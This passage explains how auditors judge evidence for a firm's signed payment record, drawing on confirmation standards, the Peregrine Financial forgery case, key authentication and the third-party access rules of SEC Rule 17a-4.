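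The company's own records rank higher on this scale if the company has effective controls over them. These controls include a key in a hardware module, a rule that two people must approve changes, and a separate signing process. A signed r4 can therefore deserve more trust than a line in a spreadsheet, but both are less reliable than a statement that the bank sends to the auditor.

Auditors call such a statement an external confirmation. Under AS 2310, the US standard on confirmations, the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request and receives the answer directly. The fraud at Peregrine Financial Group, a US futures broker, shows why direct contact with the bank matters. Its head, Russell Wasendorf, confessed in 2012 to forging bank statements for almost twenty years. He had given auditors a post-office box as the bank's address, collected their requests there, and mailed back forged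 replies. More than $200 million of customers' money was missing. The fraud emerged as the industry's regulator was moving to electronic confirmations directly with banks.

An auditor who accepts the bank's public key from the purchasing firm makes the same mistake as one who accepts the bank's address from the firm. The firm could supply a false key, and a forged bank receipt would then pass the signature check. With a key from an independent source, the auditor could authenticate a receipt even if the firm delivered it, though the firm could still leave out other receipts. US auditors must now also evaluate electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to them, including whether the company might have modified it. A signature by the outside party is a good way to check for changes.

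Auditors also distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (no events are missing from the record). Zhao and colleagues cite the international standard ISA 315 for this distinction, which is easy to miss with a signed log. An auditor can test both by checking that each of the firm's receipts appears on the bank's list, and then the reverse.

An ordinary financial audit might never examine r4, because auditors test samples and concentrate on errors large enough to matter to the accounts. The customer would need a separate engagement to check the claim that every payment was within the limit. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for such engagements, an auditor must first consider whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. If the bank refused to release its records, the auditor might have to decline the job, even if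 the firm had signed its own records well.

### The outside party in SEC Rule 17a-4

For decades, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required US securities brokers that stored records electronically to keep them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Each of these brokers also had to appoint a designated third party, an outsider who had access to the records and promised the regulators in writing to download and hand them over if the broker failed to do so.

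A customer could ask the purchasing firm for a similar arrangement, which would prevent the firm from withholding r4 once r4 was in the store. But the third party only guaranteed access. It didn't watch the trades or write its own account of them, so it couldn't supply a record that the broker had never made.

The SEC relaxed both requirements in 2022. A broker may now use an ordinary system if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail that records every change and deletion and who made it, and that lets someone re-create the original. A senior officer of the broker who has access to the records may now give the written promise instead of an outsider. Brokers had objected to the cost and security risk of giving a third party access to their systems. An officer who breaks the promise is answerable to the SEC, which is a deterrent. The purchasing firm has no such regulator, so its customer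 would have more reason to insist on an outsider.
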